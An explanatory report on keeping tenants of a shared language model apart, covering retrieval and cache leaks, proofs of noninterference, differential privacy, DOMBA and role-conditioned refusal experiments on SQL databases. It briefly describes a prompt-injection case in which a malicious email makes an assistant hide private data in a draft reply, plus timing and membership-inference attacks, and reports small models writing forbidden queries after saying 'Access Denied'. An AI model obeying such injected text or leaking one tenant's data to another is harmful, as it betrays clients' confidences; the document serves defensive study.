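# Can one language model keep its tenants apart? The evidence on prompts, separated contexts, fine-tuning and output filters

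## What it means to isolate the tenants of one language model

A tenant is a customer, department or single user of a shared computer system whose data and settings must not affect what the other tenants receive. A large language model is a program, trained on a very large collection of text, that produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. One such model often serves many organisations at once, so it has tenants too. Tenant isolation means that what one tenant receives does not depend on another tenant's private data. Its strict form, noninterference, requires that changing one tenant's secret leave the distribution of another tenant's outputs unchanged. The term covers only what tenants can learn about each other, not whether the company that runs the model may read their data.

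Suppose two rival law firms, Firm A and Firm B, use the same model. Each advises a company that wants to buy the same manufacturer. A memo in Firm A's files records that its client will pay at most $410 million, and Firm B's client would gain a great deal from knowing that figure.

Law firms share AI services in this way. A co-founder of the legal AI company Harvey said that it serves 80% of the top 100 law firms (Ambrogi, 2026, *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*). For years Harvey sent its customers' work to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* (2026). The problem also arises inside a single firm. An "ethical wall" is a set of procedures that stops confidential information from passing between colleagues whose clients have conflicting interests. If a wall fails, a court can disqualify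 the whole firm from the case (Pereyra, 2026, *Agents and Ethical Walls*). Teams on opposite sides of a wall are separate tenants, even though they share an employer and a software contract.

### Why tenants share a model

The obvious remedy is to give each firm its own copy of the model. The objection is cost, and it comes from the way the hardware works. To produce a token, a chip has to read all of the model's weights (the numbers that training has set) from memory. One reading can serve many requests at once if the operator groups them into a batch. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a model on one chip with short inputs:

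chip-seconds per token = max( pN / (bB), 2N / C )

Here N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, b the number of requests in the batch, B the bytes the chip can read per second, and C the arithmetic operations it can perform per second. The left-hand term is the time spent reading the weights, which the whole batch shares. The right-hand term is the time spent on arithmetic, which the chip must do separately for each request. The chip reads and computes at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the cost. Cost per token is inversely proportional to b until the two terms are equal, at b* = pC / 2B, and is constant for larger batches.

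*Minions* (2025), a study of dividing work between personal devices and cloud models, puts that point above 100 requests for most models and hardware. By Erdil's formula, a private copy handling one request at a time would then use over 100 times as much chip time per token as a full shared batch.

Few firms would leave a copy that idle, but light use is common. In *Aegaeon*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 779 models on Alibaba Cloud's marketplace and found that 94.1% received only 1.35% of requests but occupied 17.7% of about 30,000 chips. These were different models, not private copies of one model, but both waste chips because requests to separate models cannot share a batch. This waste is shrinking. By switching models in and out between tokens, Xiang and colleagues cut the chips needed for several dozen models from 1,192 to 213. But in *Position*, Microsoft researchers Bhatt,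 Rajore and colleagues (2025) judge a separately fine-tuned model for every user to be "prohibitively expensive".

A deployment described as "dedicated" may still share resources with other customers. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service lets a provider create a separate deployment for each tenant, with its own web address and quota, but Microsoft's guide to the service says that other Azure customers share the underlying models. The guide to AI from the IARDC, which regulates lawyers in Illinois, says that any cloud service involves some sharing of resources among its customers.

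### Where a tenant's information can sit

Firm A's memo, or some effect of it, can be in the model's context window, in its weights, or in the temporary state of the software that serves the model.

The context window is the text that the model takes as input when it produces an answer. It usually starts with a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, followed by the conversation so far. Retrieval software often searches a document collection and adds passages relevant to the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Memory software often adds notes from earlier sessions.

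Retrieval is a likely source of accidental leaks, because search engines rank passages by relevance, regardless of permission. If both firms' files are in one index and a lawyer at Firm B asks about bids for the manufacturer, Firm A's memo may be the best match. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, would admit a passage to the context only if its relevance score exceeds a threshold and an access policy permits this user to read the document. Memory needs a similar check. Pereyra gives the example of an agent (a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision) that picks up a fact on one matter and later works on another matter across an ethical wall.

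Once the memo is in the context window, it is an in-context secret, meaning private data in the model's input that the model is instructed not to reveal. The model processes the instruction and the secret as parts of the same sequence of tokens.

Information can also enter the weights. A base model gets its weights from general training, mostly on material that belongs to no tenant. Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller collection, such as one firm's contracts. A common, inexpensive method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the base model and trains a small set of extra weights called an adapter. For a frozen matrix W, LoRA learns two thin matrices whose product is added to W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA of rank 64 adds 2 × 4,096 × 64, or about 524,000, which is roughly 3% of that. An operator can therefore keep one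 base model in memory and switch adapters on and off for each request.

What an adapter can reveal depends on the data used to train it. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* (2026) describes a legal model made with a rank-64 LoRA on Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, without any customer data. All of Harvey's tenants could use that adapter and learn nothing about one another from it. In a separate experiment, Harvey and a partner trained a smaller model on about 100 million tokens of invented client matters, so that the weights would hold a firm's accumulated knowledge. The approach is attractive because the trained model finished its searches with 58% fewer tokens, but if it were trained on real matters, the weights would hold client confidences. Microsoft's *Architectural approaches for AI and machine learning in multitenant solutions* advises operators to treat a model as about as sensitive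 as the raw data used to train it.

The remaining place is the KV cache, which is easy to overlook because users never see it. When serving software handles a request, it first runs the whole prompt through the model, a phase called prefill, and then adds one token at a time, a phase called decoding. In both phases it stores intermediate results for every token, called keys and values, in the cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Many systems also reuse the cache between requests that begin with the same text, which saves a lot of computation when thousands of prompts open with the same instructions. If the software does not keep tenants apart here, Firm B's request may run on results left over from Firm A's.

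*The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of state within this layer. Saved conversation state, which a user can restore and continue, needs a check on who may restore it. That check does not protect shared state that exists only to save time, such as a shared cache, which needs separation or some other control whenever one client can detect its presence.

### The forms a leak can take

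An output to Firm B can reveal Firm A's information in several forms, some much harder to notice than others. The most obvious is a verbatim copy of the sentence from the memo, including the figure. Firm B would learn nearly as much from a paraphrase ("their ceiling is a little over four hundred million"), but a search for the original wording would miss it. Bhatt and colleagues stress that a fine-tuned model can disclose restricted content in paraphrase even when it has not memorised any passage exactly.

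A conclusion drawn from the data is harder to recognise. Firm B asks what its client should bid, and the model recommends $415 million. Nothing from the memo appears in the answer, and a good adviser might have reached the same number from public accounts. The only way to tell whether the memo influenced the recommendation would be to ask the same question many times with and without the memo and compare the answers.

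Some leaks show up only in aggregate. A model tends to assign higher probability to text it was trained on than to similar text it was not. Membership inference uses this difference to guess whether a given record was in the training data. Firm B might learn in this way that Firm A had handled a certain contract, without reading any of it. Training can also change what a model tends to write. If an operator fine-tunes shared weights on Firm A's contracts, Firm B's drafts may start to include Firm A's preferred limit on indemnities. Firm B would then have learned something about how a rival negotiates without seeing its documents, and its own drafts would be shaped by another tenant's data.

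Response time alone can reveal information. If Firm B submits the opening of a document and the answer begins unusually fast, the cache probably already held that opening because somebody had submitted it recently. Security engineers call this kind of indirect route to information a side channel.

### Techniques and threats

Where an isolation technique acts largely determines which leaks it can stop. Two techniques act on the context window. Prompt conditioning uses the prompt to tell the model who is asking and what that person may be told. It takes little effort, but the secret stays in the input, so isolation depends on the model following the instruction. Context partitioning gives each tenant a separate context window, retrieval index and memory, so that Firm A's memo never enters the input for Firm B's request. Arceo and Narsing build on partitioning because they assume that the model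 may leak anything it receives. Microsoft similarly advises that the application verify tenant identifiers itself rather than rely on the model to pass them along. Harvey says its service uses a temporary context for each request, with no sharing across users or workspaces unless the customer chooses it.

Partitioning does not protect information stored in the weights, as Arceo and Narsing acknowledge. To protect that information, an operator can train a separate adapter for each tenant and load only the right one, or train access rules into one shared set of weights so that the model responds differently according to the credentials in the request. An output filter checks the generated text before the user sees it, wherever the information came from. It has a fair chance of catching the memo's exact words but a poor chance of catching the $415 million recommendation. In the serving software,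 the operator can keep tenants' caches separate and check who may restore a saved conversation.

How well any of these must work depends on the threat. The mildest is an accident, in which a lawyer at Firm B asks an ordinary question and the answer happens to contain Firm A's figure. A curious user goes further and asks outright what Firm A's client will pay, perhaps rewording the question a few times after a refusal. A determined attacker automates thousands of requests, measures response times, and hides instructions in documents that the other firm's assistant will process. Bhatt and colleagues describe an attack of this last kind, in which a malicious email makes the recipient's assistant hide private data in its draft reply.

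A result at one level often doesn't hold at the next. If a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time, a curious user who tries three times will probably learn nothing, but an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Security claims also have a stated scope. Arceo and Narsing, for example, defend against a malicious tenant, a compromised client program and a faulty tool, but exclude insiders at the operator, timing and cache attacks, and attempts to extract the model itself.

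### Measures and kinds of evidence

Most experiments on isolation count a system's right and wrong decisions. Suppose a test sends a system 1,000 requests, of which 100 ask for another firm's material and 900 are legitimate. The system correctly refuses 80 of the 100 and wrongly refuses 45 of the 900. Precision is the share of refusals that were correct, 80 out of 125, or 0.64. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of forbidden requests that the system refused, 80 out of 100, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that the system refused, 45 out of 900, or 5%. The most important errors for isolation are false permits, the 20 forbidden requests that the system answered.

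These figures depend on which decision the experimenter labels "positive". The calculation above used refusal. If permission is positive instead, the same 1,000 decisions, including the same 20 leaks, give a precision of 0.98, a recall of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.96.

Some systems and attacks produce a score instead of a decision. AUC, the area under the curve that plots true positive rate against false positive rate, equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In membership inference, a high AUC is bad for the tenant, but a low one is only weak evidence of safety. An attack that identifies 10% of the training records with certainty and guesses at random on the rest has an AUC of just 0.55, yet it exposes any client whose memo is in that 10%. The true positive rate at a very low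 false positive rate is therefore often a better measure.

Evidence on isolation comes in four kinds, and much confusion comes from using one kind to answer a question that needs another. A proof can establish that a leak is impossible, or unavoidable, in any system that meets its assumptions, but engineers have to check whether a real service meets them. In controlled experiments, researchers plant a known secret and count how often it leaks, which lets them compare techniques, though only for the models and questions they tried. A laboratory attack on serving software needs to succeed only once to establish that a leak is possible, but a failed attack may mean only that the attackers ran out of ideas. Audits and incident reports from live services show what has gone wrong with real tenants, but they include only mistakes that somebody noticed and disclosed, so they cannot establish how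 often leaks happen.

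## What can be proved about separation

Noninterference has a compact mathematical form. Let x be a request from Firm B, y an answer that Firm B might receive, and s and s′ any two values of Firm A's secret. The system isolates Firm A from Firm B if, for every choice of x, y, s and s′,

P(y | x, s) = P(y | x, s′)

Suppose the model gives the $415 million recommendation in 30% of its answers when the memo's ceiling is $410 million, and in 5% when the same memo has a ceiling of $380 million. Isolation has then failed, because Firm B could learn something about the ceiling by asking repeatedly and counting how often the recommendation appears.

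### Where the definition comes from

Computer scientists studied this problem long before language models existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data without the program passing the data to its owner. A confined program must be memoryless, keeping nothing from one call to the next. The safest rule, which Lampson called total isolation, also forbids it to call any other program. Lampson thought this impractical, because even routine requests to the operating system can carry a signal. A program could encode data in the bill it issues, or vary its workload so that another program on the same machine can read the pattern from changes in speed. Lampson called routes of this last kind, which nobody designed to carry information, covert channels.

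A language model is memoryless in Lampson's sense if its weights are fixed and it starts every request with an empty context. Fine-tuning it on customers' files or sharing a cache between customers gives it a memory.

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines separation for a machine that receives commands from many users and shows each user some output. A group of users does not interfere with another user if deleting all of the group's commands from a sequence leaves the output that user sees at the end unchanged. This must hold for every possible sequence of commands, including those that no tester would think to try.

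Their machine always gives the same output for the same commands, whereas a language model usually samples its answers at random. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares probabilities. Let D be all the documents in a system and D_U the documents that every member of a group U may read. If two collections D and D′ have the same D_U, the system must give U the same distribution of answers, however the other documents differ and even if they are absent. The equation at the start of this section is the case in which only Firm A's secret differs.

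### When separation holds by construction

A model's answer y depends on its input x, its weights θ and the state h of the serving software. If Firm A's secret s has entered none of these, the probability of the answer is some function g(y; x, θ, h). Since s does not appear in g, replacing it with another secret s′ leaves that probability unchanged. This holds however well the model follows instructions and however cleverly Firm B words its request, because no wording can extract a secret that had no effect on the computation.

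Wutschitz and colleagues apply this argument to two designs. One trains a separate model on D_U for each group of users. The other keeps a single model trained on public data and lets it retrieve passages only from D_U. Both satisfy noninterference, but the retrieval design is much easier to update when access rights change. If a lawyer loses access to a file, the next search can leave the file out, whereas a model trained on it would need retraining.

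The condition applies to every component that affects the answer. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) describes a model built from separate modules, each trained on one collection of data. The model activates only modules that the user may use. The paper points out that the component that chooses among modules can leak information through its choices if it learned from everyone's data, so this component uses only data that the user may access.

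When the secret is in the context, the probability of an answer is now g(y; x, r, s, θ, h), where r is the instruction not to reveal s. The secret is an argument of the function, so the equation holds only if the network computes the same distribution for every value of s. The standard design of a language model doesn't force it to, because each new token can draw on everything earlier in the context, which is how the model uses a document. How close the model comes to ignoring s depends on what it learned in training. Testing can disprove isolation by finding two secrets that produce different distributions, but no finite number of tests can prove it. Evidence about instructions in prompts therefore has to be experimental.

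### Training only on what every user may read

Bhatt and colleagues propose giving a user access to a fine-tuned model only if that user is allowed to read every document used to fine-tune it. The proof is that the starting model is public, and the changes to its weights come entirely from documents the user could already read.

A company has to choose which documents to train a model on, because if it trains on all of them, nobody may be cleared to use the result. Bhatt and colleagues represent this choice as a graph with documents on one side and users, or groups of users, on the other. An edge joins a user to a document if the document's access list includes that user. A biclique is a set of users and a set of documents in which every user has an edge to every document. They prove that an operator can safely fine-tune a model on the documents in a biclique and give it to the users in the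 same biclique. This follows almost immediately from the definitions, and the graph is useful mainly because it turns a security question into a search for bicliques.

Take three lawyers at one firm. Ana and Ben advise a bidder, and Chen works for another client across an ethical wall. All three may read the firm's style guide. Only Ana and Ben may read the due-diligence notes and the bid memo, and only Chen may read the other client's file. The firm has these options, among others:

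| Documents used in training | Who may use the model | Users × documents |
|---|---|---|
| Style guide | Ana, Ben, Chen | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Style guide, due-diligence notes, bid memo | Ana, Ben | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Style guide, other client's file | Chen | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| All four | Nobody | 0 × 4 = 0 |

A model that serves everyone can be trained only on the style guide. Training it on the notes and the memo as well makes it more useful for the deal, but Chen can then no longer use it. Bhatt and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between entity coverage (how many users get the model) and document coverage (how much of the material it learns from).

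If an administrator names the intended users, the software only has to scan the access lists for documents that all those users may read. Otherwise, one reasonable goal is to find the biclique with the most edges, which here is the second row. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large graph. Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut. For each distinct access list, their algorithm collects every document that all the people on the list may read, then adds anyone else who may read all of those documents. It discards candidates below a minimum size and keeps the one with the most edges. The example has three distinct lists, which produce the first three rows, and the algorithm picks the second.

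The shortcut can miss the largest biclique. Suppose there are only two documents, one open to Ana, Ben and Chen and the other to Ana, Ben and a fourth lawyer, Dora. The largest biclique joins Ana and Ben to both documents and has four edges. No access list consists of just Ana and Ben, so the algorithm finds only candidates with three edges. Such a miss reduces coverage but doesn't weaken security, since every candidate satisfies the rule. Bhatt and colleagues expect misses to be uncommon in large companies, where a few access lists usually govern many documents. Microsoft offers an initial version of the method in Copilot Tuning, a product organisations use to fine-tune models on their own data.

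An operator could also train a model for every combination of permissions, but *SecureLLM* (2024) dismisses this as impractical because the number of models grows exponentially with the number of separately protected collections. Fifty collections give 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion. Organisations would use only a small fraction of these, but they would still have to train and store a model for each one they used.

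The rule is most useful inside a single organisation. Firm A and Firm B have no confidential documents in common, so a model that serves both may not be trained on either firm's files. The rule also has to hold over time, so if Ben leaves the deal team, he must lose access to the model as well as to the memo.

### Differential privacy and the size of a tenant

Differential privacy takes a different approach. It lets private data affect the model but limits how much difference any one contribution can make. A training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one contribution, and any set S of possible results,

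Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε (epsilon) sets the largest factor by which the contribution can change a probability, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, the factor is e, or about 2.7. If both are zero, the two probabilities must be equal. Wutschitz and colleagues note that this amounts to noninterference, provided users may read the data they contribute. They add that a training method can achieve this only by ignoring the sensitive data.

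The usual method is DP-SGD, which modifies ordinary training. Training computes a gradient for each record, the direction in which that record would move the weights. DP-SGD shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length, then adds random noise to the total. A single record can therefore move the weights only a little, and the noise hides much of that movement. The model still learns patterns that many records share, because their gradients add up.

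Differential privacy applied to single records is weak for tenant isolation because a tenant has many records. If the privacy parameter is ε for one record, the basic rule gives kε for a group of k records, and δ grows too. At ε = 1 per record, the guarantee for a tenant with 50 records allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, even before δ is counted.

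Suppose, for example, that δ = 0 and that a model trained without Firm A's files would state the $410 million ceiling with a probability of one in a billion. If the figure appears in one record, training on that record can raise the probability to at most 2.7 in a billion. If it appears in ten, the limit is about 22 in a million. With 21 or more records, the calculated limit exceeds 1, so the theorem no longer restricts how often the model might state the figure, though the model wouldn't necessarily leak it. A deal's ceiling could easily appear in 21 emails, drafts and notes.

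The basic rule gives a pessimistic bound, and researchers have derived tighter ones for DP-SGD. An operator can also protect each user as a unit. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that averages the gradients from each user's records, caps the size of that average, and then adds noise. The stated ε then covers everything the user contributed. But the noise has to hide a whole user's contribution instead of a single record, and its effect on the average update shrinks only as the number of users in each batch grows, so this method is much more practical for a service with millions of users than for one with twenty law firms.

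Chua and colleagues also measured how much user-level protection worsens a model's predictions. They fine-tuned a small model, GPT-2 with 125 million weights, on emails from the energy company Enron, treating each sender as a user. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so lower is better. With up to ten emails per sender and the tighter group bounds, perplexity was 19.5 without privacy, 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1. On a collection of book summaries, with each book as the protected unit, perplexity rose only from 25.6 without privacy to 27.3 at ε = 1.

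The Enron result probably understates the difficulty for a law firm. The most prolific sender had written 5,049 emails, but training used at most ten of them. A firm that wants a model to learn from its files would not want to discard nearly all of them. Tiwari and colleagues worked with collections of 3,000 to 900,000 samples, and each collection needed protection as a whole. Users also share information with each other. If Ana writes down the ceiling and Ben repeats it in his own email, a guarantee for each sender does not fully protect the figure. Wutschitz and colleagues say it is often unrealistic to assume that contributors are independent where people work together.

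### DOMBA: requiring two models to agree

*DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) treats a secret as something that one model has learned and another has not. It divides the access levels (here, the tenants) into two partitions and trains a submodel on each. It then combines their predictions so that a token gets a high probability only if both submodels give it one. The generated text can therefore use knowledge common to both partitions, such as how to write a contract, but should not reveal a figure that only one submodel has learned.

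For each submodel i, DOMBA first divides a token's probability p_i(t) by the geometric mean of the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary. The result, r_i(t), measures how strongly the submodel prefers that token to a typical one. In the strictest version the combined probability is

p(t) = min(r₁(t), r₂(t)) / Σ_u min(r₁(u), r₂(u))

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Suppose Firm A's files give the token "410" a score of 5,000 in one submodel, while the other submodel gives it a score of 2. The minimum is 2. An ordinary average would be 2,501, and the secret would get through. Segal and colleagues also allow other averages that stay within a fixed multiple of the minimum. The harmonic mean is one of them, and here it gives about 4.

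Firm A still needs access to its own knowledge. DOMBA therefore copies the submodel that has not seen Firm A's files and trains the copy on them. Requests from Firm A go to two submodels that have both seen its files, so taking the minimum no longer removes the files' contents.

Segal and colleagues prove that the combined model's score for any token is at most γ times the lower of the two submodels' scores. When the submodels are combined by taking the minimum of their scores, γ is no more than the square root of the geometric mean, over the vocabulary, of the factor by which they disagree. If that mean is 4, γ is at most 2. Segal and colleagues also prove that no other way of combining the submodels could guarantee a smaller limit than that square root. This guarantee is much weaker than noninterference. The limit applies to each token separately, so at γ = 2 a ten-token phrase could gain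 a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

For their experiments they used recipes and film reviews as stand-ins for confidential files, with each dish or film as a separate access level, and a 117-million-weight model from 2018. These were the results after two passes through the training data:

| Measure | Data | One model trained on everything | DOMBA | Separate model per access level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
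| Perplexity on authorised material | Recipes | 15.6 | 16.9 | 27.9 |
| | Film reviews | 41.6 | 42.5 | 54.2 |
| AUC of an attack that guesses secrets | Recipes | 0.81 | 0.54 | not tested |
| | Film reviews | 0.83 | 0.62 | not tested |

DOMBA kept most of the benefit of training on all the data and did much better than separate models, which each had too little data. The attack tried to tell sensitive phrases, such as the names of a film's cast, from similar non-sensitive ones. DOMBA removed most, but not all, of the attacker's advantage over guessing. It lost more performance on dishes and films absent from the training data, where its perplexity was 27% higher for recipes and 8% higher for reviews than that of one model trained on everything. It also has to run two models for every request, which offsets part of the saving from sharing a model.

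The method assumes that the two partitions have no secrets in common, which looks fragile for rival law firms. A company for sale may give every bidder the same confidential information pack. If Firm A and Firm B act for two of the bidders and are in different partitions, both submodels learn the pack's contents, and taking the minimum no longer hides them from a third firm. The operator could put both firms in one partition, but only if it knew their files overlapped. Segal and colleagues suppose that organisations can usually find a suitable division, and leave the question to future research.

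### The dispute over guarantees

Bhatt and colleagues argue that only deterministic access control can reliably prevent leaks. They object to differential privacy because a useful model often needs a large ε, and because protecting a large group of related records would ruin the model. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues take the same position in *Permissioned LLMs* (2025). They call access control a "zero-sum game" in which probabilistic solutions are not satisfactory, and they give a correctness proof for a system that uses only the adapters a user is cleared for.

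Researchers who work on differential privacy consider a bounded leak acceptable if it lets a model learn from data that would otherwise go unused. Chua and colleagues call the technique a promising solution and try to find the best balance between privacy and usefulness. Wutschitz and colleagues prefer retrieval with access checks, but they report that values of ε up to 10 have weakened real attacks, even though in theory only values up to about 1 offer meaningful protection. Lampson earlier suggested limiting the capacity of covert channels as a cheaper alternative to closing them, for customers willing to accept some leakage. It is still uncertain how much protection a given ε provides in practice. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) describes the effectiveness of differential privacy on language models as unclear, especially across fine-tuning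 methods.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "probabilistic", which Bhatt and colleagues apply to both differential privacy and output filters. A filter's error rate comes from tests on a set of examples, and a new attack can make it much higher. Differential privacy gives a proven bound that holds against every attack on the trained model, including attacks nobody has invented yet, but the bound is useful only if it is small enough.

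Whether strict separation or differential privacy is the better choice depends mostly on the tenants. Tiwari and colleagues favour strict separation but concede that differential privacy may be better for a service with millions of users, because a separate module for each would cost too much. In such a service, each person contributes little and the operator mainly wants to learn what people have in common. The two law firms are nearly the opposite case. There are few tenants, each has many related files, and one number may be worth millions of dollars. The argument for strict separation is much stronger for them, and I don't expect a better method of accounting for ε to change that.

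### What the proofs assume

The proofs of strict separation are also limited, because each covers a simplified system. Most obviously, they assume that the access lists are correct. If an employee accidentally shares the bid memo with the whole company, everyone is allowed to read it, and the system can show Chen the ceiling without violating noninterference. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that lists can be wrong and can change. Wutschitz and colleagues treat their labels as reliable but note that mistakes and deliberate tampering occur.

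The proofs also assume that each request reaches the right data and the right weights. Jayaraman and colleagues place their model inside a larger system that authenticates users and attaches the correct permissions to every query. If that system attaches Firm A's permissions to Firm B's query, the model will work as designed and use Firm A's adapter to answer Firm B. Goguen and Meseguer likewise left user authentication out of their theory, along with the case where someone infers a secret by combining information they are allowed to see.

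The one-line proof also assumes that the serving software leaves no trace of the secret in the state h, so Firm B's requests must not be able to use a cache that Firm A's requests can change. The equation covers leaks through response time only if y includes the timing as well as the text. Tiwari and colleagues require that protected data have no influence on when the output ends, but this does not cover the delay before it starts.

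Engineers can check some of these assumptions by inspecting code and configuration. Goguen and Meseguer insisted on verifying that the code matches the design, as well as verifying the design itself. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) includes a noninterference theorem for excluded content and describes it as establishing "a sufficient architecture, not an automatic property of a language model". Inspection may never find every covert channel. Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to identify them all in a system of even moderate complexity, and the systems that serve language models are far more complex than the ones he had in mind.

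## Experiments that tell the model whom it may answer

Prompt conditioning comes with no proof of isolation, but it needs no training, and an operator can change the policy between requests. When Ben leaves the deal team, an administrator deletes his name from the system prompt and the change takes effect immediately.

Another argument for telling the model whom it may answer is that conventional permissions usually apply to whole documents. Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contextual Candour* that one document often mixes restricted and unrestricted facts, and that an organisation with millions of documents can't split them all by sensitivity. A model can also combine several documents into a conclusion that appears in none of them. Suppose Firm A's instruction is "tell nobody outside the deal team how high our client might go". That covers the memo, an email that hints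 at the figure, and an estimate that someone could work out from both. An access list can't express this rule, but a model might be able to understand and follow it.

### Database questions with a known right answer

To test this, an experimenter has to know which requests the model should have refused. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2026) made this easy to determine by using databases. Many companies let staff ask a database questions in plain English, which a model translates into SQL, the standard language for database queries. The paper took two existing collections of questions with correct SQL answers, Spider and BIRD, and added four roles to every database. Role 1 can read everything, Role 2 only some of the tables, Role 3 only selected columns of every table, and Role 4 very little.

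A program then compared the tables and columns in each correct query with each role's permissions and labelled the request "permit" or "deny". This produced about 19,600 labelled requests on 153 Spider databases and 35,800 on 80 BIRD databases. BIRD is the harder and more realistic collection, with larger databases and longer policies.

The experiment compared three designs. In the one-step design, a model receives the database structure, the user's identity, the access policy and the question, and either writes the query or refuses. In the two-model design, one model writes the query without seeing the policy, and a second model, the verifier, checks whether the query complies with the policy. In the fine-tuned design, a single model again does both jobs, using a LoRA adapter trained on roughly equal numbers of permitted and refused requests from Spider.

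These are the F1 scores, counting refusal as the positive decision. The first two designs had no worked examples in their prompts.

| Requests | Model | One step | Second model checks | Fine-tuned on Spider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | GPT-4o-mini | 0.797 | 0.877 | not tested |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.713 | 0.871 | 0.878 |
| | Mistral 7B | 0.599 | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| BIRD | GPT-4o-mini | 0.701 | 0.852 | not tested |
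| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.633 | 0.839 | 0.646 |
| | Mistral 7B | 0.552 | 0.816 | 0.663 |

The second check helped every model in the table. Checking is easier because the verifier can see which columns the query uses, whereas a model working in one step has to predict them while writing the query. GPT-4o-mini was the verifier whichever model wrote the query, which probably explains why the scores with the check are so close together. GPT-4o-mini's own recall on Spider rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with the check, so the share of forbidden requests that got through fell from 29% to 14%.

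F1 can rise even when isolation gets worse. With DeepSeek-R1 (a 14-billion-weight version) writing the queries for Spider, the check raised F1 from 0.832 to 0.883 but lowered recall from 0.919 to 0.868, so the system refused fewer permitted requests but let more forbidden ones through. The benefit also depended on the prompt. When Klisura and colleagues added worked examples, the check reduced GPT-4o-mini's F1 from 0.832 to 0.775 on Spider and from 0.780 to 0.720 on BIRD.

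The choice of verifier also mattered. With Mistral 7B checking GPT-4o-mini's Spider queries, the system caught 95% of forbidden requests, but nearly half of its refusals were wrong. An operator who cares only about isolation might accept so many wrong refusals, but most users would not.

Fine-tuning gave the best result on Spider, which supplied the training data, but a poor one on BIRD. Mistral's F1 fell from 0.933 on Spider to 0.663 on BIRD, well below what the second check achieved. The model had evidently learned patterns specific to Spider's databases more than it had learned to apply a policy in general. This matters for a service with many tenants because each new customer brings its own data and rules.

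Some failures were cruder. Smaller models, including Mistral 7B, occasionally began with "Access Denied" and then wrote the forbidden query anyway.

### A request that is only partly allowed

Klisura and colleagues found that even one-step prompting was reliable when a request was clearly permitted or clearly forbidden. Most errors came from requests that complied with only part of the policy, such as ones combining a permitted table with a restricted one.

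One of their examples shows how this happens. A company database has a table of employees and a table of departments. A user asks for the average salary in each department. Formally, a query y complies with user u's permissions if

tab(y) ⊆ T_u, and col(y, t) ⊆ C_u(t) for every table t in tab(y)

Here tab(y) is the set of tables that the query reads and T_u the set that the user may read. Likewise, col(y, t) is the set of columns that the query reads in table t, and C_u(t) the set that the user may read there. The query needs four columns:

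| Column | Why the query needs it | May this user read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Department name | To label each result | Yes |
| Department number, in the department table | To match the two tables | Yes |
| Department number, in the employee table | To match the two tables | Yes |
| Salary, in the employee table | To calculate the average | No |

The user may read both tables and three of the four columns, but not the salary column. The answer would contain only averages, but the average salary in a department with one employee is that person's salary. The one-step model wrote the query. The verifier listed the columns, found that salary was forbidden and refused.

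An ordinary database would also have refused, because the policies in this experiment are standard SQL permission statements, which database software enforces exactly. Klisura and colleagues accept this but argue that the model should still be given the policy, because this avoids wasted work. In a simulation of 2,000 requests, an agent that checked permissions first made 2,734 model calls, compared with 5,168 for one that kept writing and repairing queries that could never run. Average response time fell from 4.4 seconds to 0.5. That is a good reason to put the policy in the prompt, but the database provides the security in such a system.

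This exposes a limit of the whole approach to testing. A program can label the requests only if the rules are precise, in which case a program can also make the decisions. The best argument for relying on a model's judgement concerns vaguer rules, such as "tell nobody how high our client might go", and no program supplies the right answer for those.

### Longer policies and combined rules

Performance also fell as policies grew. Klisura and colleagues divided the BIRD policies into three groups, with average lengths of about 2,700, 8,000 and 22,700 characters. These are the F1 scores:

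| Design | Short policies | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (GPT-4o-mini, with worked examples) | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Second model checks (GPT-4o-mini for both) | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuned (Mistral 7B) | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

Long policies are what large organisations have, so the right-hand column is probably the best guide to how these models would do in practice.

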